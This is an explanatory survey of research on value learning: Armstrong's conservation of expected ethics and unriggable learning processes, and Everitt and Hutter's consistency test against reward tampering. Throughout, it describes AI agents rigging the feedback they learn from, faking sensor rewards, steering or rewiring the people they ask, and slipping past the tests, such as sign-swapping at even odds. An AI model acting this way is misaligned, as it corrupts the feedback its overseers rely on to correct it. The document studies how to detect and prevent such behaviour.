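A problem arises when the agent can predict the answer. The next table compares asking with two ways of staying silent. In the first, the agent stays 50–50 about its values until it hears an answer. In the second, its belief in an answer already matches the probability it assigns to hearing that answer.

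| Chance that the answer is "hard" | Ask | Stay silent at 50–50 | Stay silent but believe the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ¾ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last column describes the agent the readers had in mind. With a ¾ chance of "hard", for instance, it expects 3 × ¼ = 0.75 from making the easy option and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from making the hard one. For this agent, asking is never worse than silence, as Good's theorem implies. Silence is better only in the middle column, and only when the agent is more than 75% sure of hearing "hard".

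Armstrong argues that an agent can be Bayesian and still be in the middle column. He supposes that the child who takes a biscuit without asking gives 0 points to not stealing it, 1 to stealing it without having asked, and −1 to stealing it after a parent has said no. These are legitimate scores for complete courses of events, and a child who has them and expects a no is rational not to ask. Good's proof assumes that making the observation doesn't affect anything on which the success of an act depends. Asking violates this assumption because it changes what stealing is worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post on the hidden assumptions in the proof, calls the proof's general conclusion "clearly false".

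One reader thought the child might be avoiding the harsher punishment for defying an explicit order, and Armstrong granted that the example isn't perfect. Still, an agent for which stealing is wrong only if it asks doesn't violate probability theory. We object to it because we think right and wrong shouldn't depend on whether the agent asks, any more than on whether the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars. Conservation of expected ethics would hold automatically if morality were a fixed fact that the agent was trying to discover, but a learning rule doesn't have to treat morality that way.

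### The conditional rule

The plain rule misses the mixed statement because two changes cancel out. If cake is the easy option, the announcement takes the probability of the cake function from ½ to 0. If cake is the hard option, it takes it from ½ to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the law to hold in each of these cases separately. For every reward function R, action a and fact h,

E[P_later(R) | h, a] = P_now(R | h)

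Suppose h is "cake is easy" and the agent knows it would hear "the moral option is the hard one" if it asked. Given h, asking would bring the probability of the cake function to 0, so the rule requires that probability to be 0 already, even if the agent doesn't ask. An agent that doesn't ask will then make one of the hard option and score 1, as it would after asking. If the agent can't predict the answer, asking moves the probability to 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average given h stays at ½ and the rule allows it to ask.

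Armstrong states the rule for any fact h, but as with the coin, h should be something that the action doesn't affect. Suppose cakes and deaths are equally easy to produce, the agent doesn't know what the programmer will say, and an agent that doesn't ask picks one at random. Let h be "the agent bakes a cake". If the agent asked and then baked a cake, it must have heard "cake", so the cake function has probability 1. If it baked a cake without asking, the probability is still ½. Because these probabilities differ, the rule would flag an honest question.

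An agent that obeys the conditional rule, and judges its future actions by the values it will then have, has no reason to avoid learning about facts, values or mixtures of the two. It still looks for information about values when that would help it decide, but it gains nothing extra from having its values settled. Designers might also want the agent to actively seek out its values early on. Armstrong warns that adding such a drive would again give the agent a reason to avoid learning, because it would do better by avoiding anyone likely to make it less sure of what it had learned.

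He also doubted that anyone could build such an agent. One idea was to start with rough probabilities for values and facts and adjust them until all the equations hold, but he didn't know whether this could work in general, or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. He thought the rule might be too strong to be useful, in which case designers would have to limit the facts it covers. Checking the equations one by one is a problem when there are many facts, since thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

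A designer could satisfy all the equations at once by giving the agent a single probability model that treats the correct values as an unknown fact the agent's actions can't change. But the designer would then have to specify how people's answers count as evidence about that fact, and the conditional rule doesn't determine this.

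## How is the rule made into a formal test of a learning process?

Conservation of expected ethics compares an agent's beliefs about values before and after an action, but it doesn't specify what the agent's present belief is or which courses of action to compare. Armstrong and colleagues settled both questions in 2020 by testing the learning process itself. They calculate which reward function the agent should expect to end up with under each policy it could follow. The process passes only if that reward function is the same for every policy.

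### The parts of the framework

An agent takes an action, receives an observation, takes another action and so on, for a fixed number of turns n. The record after m turns is a history:

h_m = a₁o₁a₂o₂…a_m o_m

A complete history is a record of all n turns. The policy π assigns a probability to each action, given the history so far. The environment μ assigns a probability to each observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The probability of a complete history is the product of all these probabilities.

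The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, over the possible environments and updates it by Bayes's rule. For the child who asks one parent about a career, n is 1 and there are four environments, one for each pair of answers the mother and father might give.

The learning process, ρ, turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h_n, ρ). The child's process still treats any answer as final. The prior therefore covers the factual question of what the parents would say, while ρ determines what their answers imply about values. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows both the prior and ρ and chooses only its policy.

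They define ρ on complete histories because, partway through a history, there may be no fact about what the agent should believe. Before deciding which parent to ask, a child who knows that the parents disagree has no settled probability of ending up with the banker function. The designer could set this probability to ½ for now, but the child would then know in advance which way it would move.

This definition of a learning process, from *Learning and manipulating learning*, is broad enough to include an agent that writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, and then takes what it reads there as the truth. The post describes this as hardly learning, but keeps the broad term because people also call "ask your programmer" a learning process, which is "very much riggable".

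### What "unriggable" means

A reward function is a list of scores, one for each complete history, so you can average two of them score by score. If R_B is the banker function and R_D the doctor function, a child who is split 50–50 has the average function ½R_B + ½R_D, which gives every record 5.5 points. After a complete history, the average is

e_ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) × R

A learning process is unriggable for the prior ξ if, at every history h_m, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

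Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h_n)

The sum runs over all the complete histories that could follow h_m. If any two policies give different results, the process is riggable.

The definition applies at any point in the record. It requires that the agent's plans not affect the average of the reward functions it would have learned by the end, taken over every way the record could end from that point. The plans can still affect how much the agent learns, just as looking at the coin on the rock shows how it landed without changing the expected probability of heads.

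This is the second form of conservation of expected ethics, which compares actions with each other, extended to whole policies. The first form then follows. Since every policy gives the same average, you can call that average the agent's present expected reward function, e_ρ(h_m). Now let the agent take any action a and carry on however it likes. That is also a policy, so it must lead to the same average. Splitting it up by the next observation, o, gives

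e_ρ(h_m) = Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e_ρ(h_m a o)

The expected next value equals the present value whatever the agent does, so the expected reward function is a martingale.

The two forms gave different results earlier for an agent that stayed at 50–50 even though it knew the programmer would announce "cake" whatever it did. They can't differ in that way here, because the present belief comes from the forecast and the designer doesn't set it separately. This agent's probability for the cake function would therefore be 1 from the start.

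The definition compares average reward functions rather than probabilities. With only two different functions, both comparisons give the same result, because any change in the probabilities changes the average. But suppose the child had a third possible career whose function gave every record 5.5 points. Being certain of that career would produce the same average as being split between banking and medicine. An agent that maximises expected reward would behave identically in both cases, so the test treats them as equivalent.

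### Running the test

For a small example, the test takes three steps:

1. List the policies the agent could follow.
2. For each policy, find the probability of every complete history and use these probabilities to average the reward functions the agent would learn.
3. Compare the averages. If any two differ, the process is riggable.

Here is the result for the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor":

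| Policy | What the child hears | Expected reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | "Banker" | R_B |
| Ask the father | "Doctor" | R_D |
| Toss a coin to decide whom to ask | Either, with probability ½ each | ½R_B + ½R_D |

The process fails the test. The coin toss doesn't affect the comparison, because the result for a policy that randomises is always an average of the results for policies that don't.

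The same process can pass if the child has different beliefs. Let m be the probability that the mother will say "banker" and f the probability that the father will. The expected probability of the banker function is m if the child asks the mother and f if the child asks the father, so the process passes exactly when m = f. It passes if the child is sure that the parents agree. It also passes if the child treats their answers as two independent coin tosses, although the choice of whom to ask can then still affect the result in a way the expected probability doesn't show.

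The result therefore applies to a learning process together with a prior, and it can change if the agent finds out more about the people it asks. Suppose the child with the coin-toss beliefs overhears what the mother is going to say. The child now knows what answer the mother would give but not what the father would say, so the process fails the test. Because the definition applies after every history, the test detects this as long as the designers listed overhearing among the possible observations.

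In a comment under Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested comparing the test to a medical trial in which the agent's decision is the treatment and the reward function is the outcome. Passing the test is like finding that the treatment has no effect on average.

Listing every policy soon becomes impossible. With two actions, two observations and ten turns, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies that don't randomise. The martingale equation lets you start with the last turn and work backward instead, checking at each history that every action leads to the same average. This example has 349,525 histories to check, which is easy for a computer. The method would still be impractical for a conversation, where each turn could be any paragraph of text.

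### What failing the test costs

So far the child's failure has done no obvious harm. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother, which applies under both reward functions:

| Action | Points from the banker function | Points from the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

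Asking the father scores one point higher under either function. But the child will use the banker function after asking the mother and the doctor function after asking the father. The child therefore compares 9 points for asking the mother with 1 point for asking the father, and asks the mother. Any penalty below 9 points would lead to the same choice.

A reader of an earlier post on this result, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, offered a more alarming example. An agent can give someone heroin or ask whether they want to try it, and its designers have made sure that asking always scores 2 points more than giving. If the agent gives the heroin, it sees a look of ecstasy and learns a function that gives 5 points for giving heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a function that gives −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking. The agent gives the heroin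 because it would score 5 for doing so and only 1 for asking.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty relative to a second if every possible outcome of the first is worse than every possible outcome of the second, under every reward function the process might settle on.

The words "with certainty" matter because a sensible policy can score worse on average than another policy under every reward function. Suppose two functions are equally likely to be correct. An agent can do nothing, which scores 0 under both, or it can find out which is correct and maximise that one, scoring 1 under the correct function and −2 under the other. Finding out then has an expected score of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½ under each function, which is worse than doing nothing. But it is still the better choice, because it always scores 1 under the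 correct function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* uses a similar example to explain why the definition concerns losses that are certain.

An agent that follows its best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty if its learning process is unriggable. In outline, suppose policy A beats policy B with certainty. For each reward function, you can then pick a threshold that A always exceeds and B never reaches. The agent's expected score under A is above the average of these thresholds, weighted by its chances of learning each function under A. Its expected score under B is below the same average weighted by its chances under B. In an unriggable process the two averages are equal, so the agent must prefer A.

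The main theorem is that a learning process is riggable if and only if someone could relabel its reward functions so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling changes the scores the functions give but not the rule for which histories lead to which function. It must also preserve averages, so that a 50–50 mixture of two functions becomes a 50–50 mixture of their replacements.

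The proof constructs suitable scores. For the child whose parents disagree, they are:

| Action | New banker function | New doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 |

Asking the mother makes the banker function correct and scores 1 under it, while asking the father makes the doctor function correct and scores 0 under that one. So the child asks the mother, even though asking the father would score one point higher under either function. For a longer process, the proof finds a last point at which the agent's choice of action still changes the expected reward function. It gives scores like these to two of the possible actions at that point, and 0 to every history that includes neither action.

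The theorem rules out a riggable process that is safe whatever the reward functions are. A riggable process may still cause no loss with the reward functions its designers chose. The original child, for example, could ask the mother without penalty and lost nothing. But safety under any reward functions seems a reasonable thing to want from a value learner, because designers generally use one when they can't write down the right scores themselves.

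Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in May 2020, agreed about the danger but identified a different fault. In his example, a robot serves Alice, who prefers apples to bananas. The robot infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for it to grip, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it whatever she preferred.

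Shah argues that the robot's actions came to exploit its update rule because the designers trained the actions but not the rule. He would train both, rewarding the robot for satisfying what Alice actually wants, though he grants that this can still go wrong if the designers' assumptions about her are mistaken. He disagrees more about the fix than about the test. The robot's rule would also fail the test, because throwing away the bananas changes what the robot expects to learn.

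The reader with the heroin example suggested a simpler fix, in which the agent chooses each action using its current estimate of the reward function and updates that estimate only afterward. If it considers the two functions equally likely, asking is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 and giving heroin is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2, so it asks. The reply was that the estimate itself depends on the agent's past actions. The fix also faces the problem of the naive Cake or Death agent, which judged its future choices by its current values and so had a reason not to ask.

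### Two failing processes on a grid

The grid experiments show both kinds of loss. The agents had to reach either money, for banking, or a stethoscope, for medicine, and could first visit a parent to learn which career was correct. Armstrong and colleagues trained them by Q-learning, in which a program estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. There were 36 situations, because the agent could be on any of twelve squares and could be sure of banking, sure of medicine or undecided. Each attempt lasted at most ten steps, and they repeated the training 1,000 times for each version.

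They also trained a comparison agent, for which the correct reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked, even if the agent never asked her. They judged both agents by that answer.

| What the parents would say | Agent | Policy it learned | Score by its own count | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
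| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Comparison | Go straight to the money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Go straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Both "doctor" | Comparison | Go straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first version, the riggable agent's detour loses 0.4 points under both reward functions, so training produced a sacrifice with certainty.

The second version is more worrying for anyone who monitors training by watching the score, because the riggable agent does more than five times as well as the comparison agent when measured on its own score.

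This version also shows why the list of policies has to include doing nothing. If the agent had to ask one of the parents, the process would pass the test, because both would say "doctor" and the expected probability of the banker function would be 0 whichever parent it asked. On the grid, the agent can also ask nobody, which leaves that probability at ½. The process fails because this option is available, and it is the one the agent chose.

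The process passed when the agents believed that the parents agreed on a career but didn't know which one. Both agents then learned to ask the father, who was nearer, and act on his answer, scoring 5.2 on average.

### Why behaviour can't settle the question

The test applies to the learning process and can't be run on a record of what the agent did. Armstrong and colleagues point out that every value learner of this kind has the same incentives as an agent with one fixed reward function. That function's score for a complete history is the average of the scores the reward functions give it, weighted by the probabilities the learning process assigns to them after that history.

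For the child, the combined function gives 10 points to any record in which a parent says "banker" and 1 point to any record in which a parent says "doctor". A second child could have this function from birth and not be trying to learn anything. That child's reward function never changes, so its process passes the test. If they know what each parent will say, both children ask the mother, and watching them could never reveal which child had a riggable process.

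An auditor therefore needs access to the learning rule and to the probabilities the agent assigns to people's possible answers. The auditor could read both in a value learner like the one the theory describes. A language model trained on people's ratings keeps no such probabilities, so the auditor would first have to decide what to treat as the learning process, perhaps the developer's whole procedure for turning ratings into a new reward model. The auditor would then have to forecast how different behaviour by the model would change the result of that process.

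### When nearly every process fails

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. People's changes depend on what they have seen the system do, so different policies will usually lead to different changes. For the process to pass the test, its designers would have to decide in advance how every possible response counts as evidence. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" would need definitions of "ask" and "parent" that a machine could apply. If the designers later found a mistake in those definitions, a procedure for correcting it could make the process riggable again.

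A learning process can fail the test even if it looks more careful than one that passes. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The process passes if the agent immediately asks one of them at random and accepts the answer. It fails if the agent first works out which guard is truthful and accepts only that guard's answer. This is because an agent that has almost identified the truthful guard, and expects to hear "cake", can stop investigating, or force the guard to say "death", before it is sure enough to have to accept the answer.

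This warning is fair, because the careful process gives the agent a reason to interfere. Failures caused by innocent influence are harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant accepts whatever temperature a user asks for. Mentioning the true price of heating changes the request from 23 degrees to 20, so the process fails the test. The calculation is exactly the same if the assistant invents a high price and the user again asks for 20.

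Carroll and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with their example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. They could change the story without changing the mathematics, and in some versions the influence seemed desirable. They conclude that a case's formal structure may not be enough to determine how the system should behave.

Influence can even be necessary for getting good feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed how people compared pairs of clips, without trying to change what they wanted. Many learning algorithms assume that people prefer the clip that earns more points, so they misinterpret the choice when someone prefers a clip with fewer points because it shows better decisions.

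The researchers tried showing people the relevant scores, training them to compare clips in a particular way, and rewording the question. The first two brought people's choices close to what the algorithm assumed, while rewording the question helped less consistently. In a follow-up, people trained to compare clips in one particular way didn't do so in a new task, perhaps because the training had tired them.

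In these experiments the researchers chose the wording. If a system chose it instead, and interpreted answers the same way regardless of the wording, its learning process would fail the test whenever the wording affected the answers. It would fail even if it always chose the wording that produced the most informative answers. A process that accounted for the effect of each wording might pass, but its designers would need to know those effects in advance.

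The number of false alarms among these failures depends on what the test is supposed to detect. If failing means that a system is manipulating people, most failures could be false alarms. A result that nearly every system gets also hardly changes the probability that any particular system is manipulative. If failing means only that a system can steer what it learns, the heating assistant should fail. If 20 degrees were easier for it to maintain, it could mention the price only to people who would respond by asking for less heat. Each statement would be true, but the assistant would be choosing whom to tell in order to make its own task easier.

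Forbidding every action that changes what the system expects to learn might leave it with very little to do. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of aligned AI behaviour for settings where people's preferences can change. Some allowed undesirable influence, and others were so cautious that in many settings the only acceptable behaviour was to do nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. One obvious measure is the gap between the highest and lowest expected probabilities that the agent can bring about, but a limit on this gap alone wouldn't limit how many points the agent would give up to exploit it. Suppose the mother will say "banker" with probability 0.51 and the father with probability 0.49, a gap of 0.02. With rewards of 10 and 1, the child gains only 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 points by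 asking the mother instead of the father. If banking were worth 1,000 points, the child would gain about 20 points from the same gap.

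## Can an agent recognise corrupted feedback by comparing its own predictions?

Comparing every policy an agent could follow takes a lot of computation, and most realistic learning processes would fail this test anyway. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed a check that needs less computation and looks at one action at a time. It leaves the learning process and its faults unchanged, but forbids the actions that would exploit those faults. It identifies these actions by comparing two predictions the agent makes about the same piece of feedback.

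### Two predictions of one reward

A capable reinforcement learner has a reason to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward. In value reinforcement learning, the agent instead treats the reward as evidence about the correct reward function, which Everitt and Hutter call a utility function, and tries to score well on that function.

A single round goes like this:

1. The agent takes an action a, which puts the world in a state s. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensor.
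2. A judge who knows the correct reward function looks at the state and gives it a score.
3. The sensor reports a reward r to the agent. If the sensor works, r is the judge's score. If the agent has interfered with it, r may be something else.

The agent has two sets of probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r in state s. This is an ordinary prediction about the world, so it uses everything the agent knows about its sensor, including any tampering. C(R) is the probability that R is the correct reward function. It implies a second prediction, C(r | s), which is the total probability of all the reward functions that give state s the score r.

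When a reward arrives, the agent updates C as though the sensor were working, even if it knows it has just rewired the sensor. It keeps the reward functions that give s the score r and drops the rest.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter show what goes wrong with a chess-playing agent that can end up in a neutral position or a lost one. It can also choose what its sensor does to the judge's score. The agent considers two reward functions, and the one for ordinary chess is correct:

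| Reward function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Reversed chess | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

An unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only reversed chess gives a lost position a score of 1, so the agent's probability for reversed chess rises from 1/3 to 1. The agent then values the lost position at 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent prefers to lose.

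The agent would have to lose as well as fake the reward. Neither reward function gives a neutral position a score of 1, so a faked reward of 1 there wouldn't support either of them. The agent has to find a state in which the faked reward is consistent with one of its reward functions.

The same thing happens with any set of reward functions. After seeing r, the agent keeps only the functions that give the state a score of r, so it values the state at r. Its expected score for an action is therefore the reward it expects its sensor to report. Without a constraint, this value learner has the same incentives as the reinforcement learner it was meant to replace.

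### Consistency-preserving actions

Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent may take only actions that meet this condition, and it chooses the one with the highest expected score.

If the agent loses with a working sensor, both predictions assign probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to +1, so the action passes. If it loses and fakes a reward of +1, it predicts that reward with probability 1, but its beliefs about values imply only 1/3, so the test forbids the action.

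The proof that this removes the incentive to fake rewards has two steps. For the first, take any reward function R and let r be the score it gives state s. R survives the update only if the sensor reports r. By Bayes's rule, its probability then becomes C(R) / C(r | s). The agent expects this to happen with probability B(r | s), so

expected posterior of R = C(R) × B(r | s) / C(r | s)

For a consistency-preserving action, the last two terms are equal and cancel, so the expected posterior equals the prior. This property, called conservation of expected ethics, holds in each state separately. For the faked reward, the formula gives reversed chess an expected posterior of 1/3 × 1 / (1/3) = 1, three times its prior.

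Conversely, the formula implies that if every expected posterior equals its prior, the two predictions must agree on every reward that the agent's beliefs allow. The probabilities of those rewards add up to 1, so both predictions give every other reward probability 0. For a single action, comparing the predictions is therefore equivalent to checking the law for values.

For the second step, write out the expected score of an action, using the expected posterior of each reward function in each state:

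score(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_R [expected posterior of R in s] × R(s)

Here B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s. For a permitted action, each expected posterior is just C(R), so

score(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_R C(R) × R(s)

The score no longer includes the reported reward and depends only on the state of the world and on what the agent already believes about values. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is still worth 0, so the agent avoids losing.

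Everitt and Hutter explain that programming this last formula directly, without the test, would fail if the agent acts more than once. If C never changed, the agent would learn nothing about values. If C changed after each reward, the agent would have a different goal at each step and a reason to stop its later selves from learning, much like the naive Cake or Death agent. The constrained agent avoids this because it still judges outcomes by the beliefs it will have after the feedback.

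### Why designers don't need a list of forbidden acts

Designers only need to be able to get two probabilities from the agent. These probabilities draw on the agent's own knowledge of how its sensor works, so designers don't have to work out which of a robot's movements might block its camera or damage its sensor. They also don't have to examine a neural network to find out whether it represents the sensor as broken, which could be very hard.

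That also limits the test to tampering that the agent foresees. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Before the robot knows this, its two predictions can agree, so the test would not stop it from stepping into the shower.

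Everitt and Hutter suggest that the feedback r could be other evidence about values, such as a person's advice about what to do, instead of a number from a sensor. The proof still works if each reward function assigns probabilities to the possible answers instead of predicting one with certainty.

The test could then apply to attempts to steer people. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils, and asks its supervisor a question worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". Suppose the robot is 99% sure it will get that answer, but only 50% sure that the supervisor prefers paper clips. Because the two probabilities differ, the test forbids the question.

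The test can also permit innocent influence. Suppose an assistant sets the heating to 20 degrees and is 90% sure that the user would want this after taking the cost into account. If it mentions the price, it expects a 90% chance that the user will approve. If it says nothing, it expects a 20% chance, because the user will feel cold without considering the cost. The assistant therefore passes the test if it mentions the price, since the two probabilities match, and fails if it says nothing.

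But this depends on which users the assistant's beliefs about values describe. If its designers had based those beliefs on users who didn't know the price, they might imply a 0.2 probability of approval. Then keeping quiet would pass and mentioning the price would fail. The designers can't use the calculation to decide which group of users to take as the standard.

### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tried the test in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: working, reversing the sign of the reward, always reporting −3, or always reporting 3. The simulation had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten possible reward functions, including constants, straight lines and waves. The agent could move to any state.

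An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent first accurately inferred its beliefs about values from its reward predictions in two states that the researchers guaranteed were uncorrupted. Under most settings, the test then left it with only the states with a working sensor.

The test also usually ruled out the sign-reversing sensor, but only because the agent's starting beliefs didn't treat positive and negative rewards of the same size as equally likely. If they had, reversing the sign wouldn't have changed the predicted probabilities. The experiment confirms that the calculation works when an agent has accurate predictions about its sensor. It doesn't show that an agent could learn such predictions, because the researchers built them in.

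### What gets through

Everitt and Hutter write that two kinds of tampering pass the test in the chess example: a sensor that always reports 0, and one that swaps +1 and −1. By their own definition, this is true only in the neutral position, where the judge's score is 0 under either reward function and all three sensors would report it correctly. In the lost position, the agent's beliefs about values imply the probabilities in the top row, and both kinds of tampering fail:

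| Sensor in the lost position | Predicts −1 | Predicts 0 | Predicts +1 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Always reports 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Swaps +1 and −1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | No |
| Always reports +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The slip matters because the paper gives the value of losing as −1/3 even with the swap. If the test allowed the swap here, losing would be worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, and the agent would lose on purpose again. The theorem still holds because the test, as defined, doesn't allow the swap.

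The swap does pass the test in the lost position if the agent considers the two reward functions equally likely, because it then expects −1 and +1 with probability ½ each, whether or not it has swapped them. The agent can lose, receive +1 where the judge gave −1, and become certain that the goal of chess is to lose. The test doesn't detect this because the agent couldn't have predicted which reward function it would come to believe.

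Everitt and Hutter answer that the agent has no incentive to tamper with the signal. At even odds, losing is worth 0 with or without the swap. Tampering usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else, so an agent with nothing to gain probably won't do it. Everitt and Hutter also point out that altering a signal can never make it more informative, and they expect the agent to prefer being better informed.

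The last point works well against a sensor stuck at 0, which destroys information. It is much weaker against the swap, which leaves the agent as certain as before, but wrong. Everitt and Hutter also accept that the agent might corrupt its feedback by accident, or that someone else might corrupt it. Accidents seem unlikely for a robot that would have to rewire itself, but they are easier to imagine for a system that talks to people, since almost anything it says could affect their answers.

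The proof covers only one action and one reward, but tampering that does no harm now can cause problems later. Suppose the agent jams its sensor at 0 in a neutral position and the game continues. The test would then forbid any move to a position that the agent thinks might deserve a score other than 0, because the sensor would still report 0. That includes winning positions, so the agent could only play for a draw.

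Another problem is that the possible reward functions could include "the correct score is whatever the sensor shows". This function fits every reading, real or faked, so feedback can never rule it out. Under the theorem, the agent values only the state of the world, but that doesn't exclude this function because the sensor is part of that state. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider limiting the candidates to functions that ignore the sensor, or nearly do. They also suggest that functions based on the sensor reading may start with too little probability to cause trouble.

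### Finding feedback to trust

The test assumes that the agent's two predictions agree whenever the sensor works. To arrange this, designers can start with states they know are uncorrupted, perhaps because they have run the agent there under supervision. They can then look for beliefs about values that would imply the rewards the agent predicts in those states.

In the chess example, one trusted lost position is enough. The agent predicts −1 there with probability 2/3, so ordinary chess must have probability 2/3. A trusted neutral position would not help, because both functions give it the same score. In general, Everitt and Hutter say designers need at least as many trusted states as the number of reward functions divided by the number of possible rewards. That means two trusted states for ten functions and seven rewards, and 100,000 for a million functions and ten rewards.

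An agent can't avoid this problem just by reasoning more about its rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with one whose true rewards are reversed. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then for any true reward function R, the scores from 1 − R can be corrupted to produce exactly the same readings. The robot from the shower example can't tell whether its shower reward or its cake-baking reward is fake. If every form of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

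Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't help enough. In some constructed cases with only two corrupt states, even a Bayesian agent that tried to allow for corruption did almost as badly as possible.

One remedy is to let the agent get feedback about a state while it is in a different one. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask somebody there whether it should spend its time in the shower. If at most q states corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn the true reward function as long as it can ask about each state from a known safe state, or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state and no known safe state, it can ask from three states and take a majority vote.

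For a system that learns from people, this suggests getting opinions from someone who wasn't part of the conversation. But the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how many sources the system can corrupt.

Designers also have to specify how feedback depends on values, because the agent never observes the correct reward function directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a common assumption, that people act more or less rationally on their preferences, may not hold for feedback the agent has tampered with.

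Everitt and Hutter left open how closely the two predictions have to match, which matters because real predictions will never agree exactly. In the chess example, moving one percentage point of probability from −1 to +1 raises the value of losing by 0.02. That value starts at −1/3, so the agent would prefer losing only if the test allowed a shift of more than about 17 percentage points. The tolerance would have to be smaller if the honest alternative were worse or the rewards were larger.

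### Longer plans and later experiments

The 2018 report by Everitt and Hutter extends the test from single actions to policies. The agent now has a planner, which forecasts what feedback a policy will produce, and a separate reward predictor, which learns from that feedback and may treat all of it as accurate. The test permits a policy only if the planner forecasts that the predictor's probability for each reward function will, on average, end up equal to its current value.

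The report proves that, under some assumptions, this removes the "direct incentive" to corrupt feedback. The agent is indifferent between two policies that lead to the same actions and observations and differ only in the feedback they produce. But it might still corrupt feedback as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Sometimes no policy passes the test. This can happen when the planner already knows exactly what the predictor will learn, as with the Cake or Death agent that knows its programmer will say "cake". In such cases, the report suggests comparing the policy with a default policy instead of the predictor's current beliefs. The test also requires both the planner and the predictor to reason as Bayesians. An agent that used one set of probabilities for planning and predicting would pass automatically, but Everitt and Hutter note that full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much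 computation.

A related, more practical method screens feedback after it arrives. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), an agent compares each reward with the one its learned reward model predicts. A large difference may only mean that the agent has found something new, so the agent checks further by simulating training with and without the new experience. It then scores both resulting policies by its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

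Unlike the 2016 test, this method lets the agent take a corrupting action but stops it from learning from the result. Opryshko and colleagues tried the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a way to earn rewards without doing what the designers wanted. Ordinary learners exploited these loopholes, while the screened agents ended up doing about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

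The agents also needed trustworthy feedback to start from. In the grid worlds, the researchers first trained them in versions without the loophole. In the robot tasks, data from random movements was enough, because those movements rarely triggered the loophole. In one grid world, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and the method worked only when the researchers gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

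## Which kinds of manipulation pass a test based on averages?

Most of the tests so far check whether an agent's actions change the average probability it expects to give each reward function. A manipulation can leave that average unchanged by pushing equal numbers of answers in opposite directions. Everitt and Hutter's sign-reversing sensor passed at even odds for this reason.

### Rewiring people in both directions

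In a short post from 2016, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong listed five things an agent could do without breaking the law for values. He thanked Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, for her help. The agent learns from people's answers and thinks two reward functions equally likely. It could:

- not ask
- ask casually
- ask emphatically
- build a robot that rewires people to give a random answer
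- build a robot that works out what people are going to say, then rewires them to say the opposite

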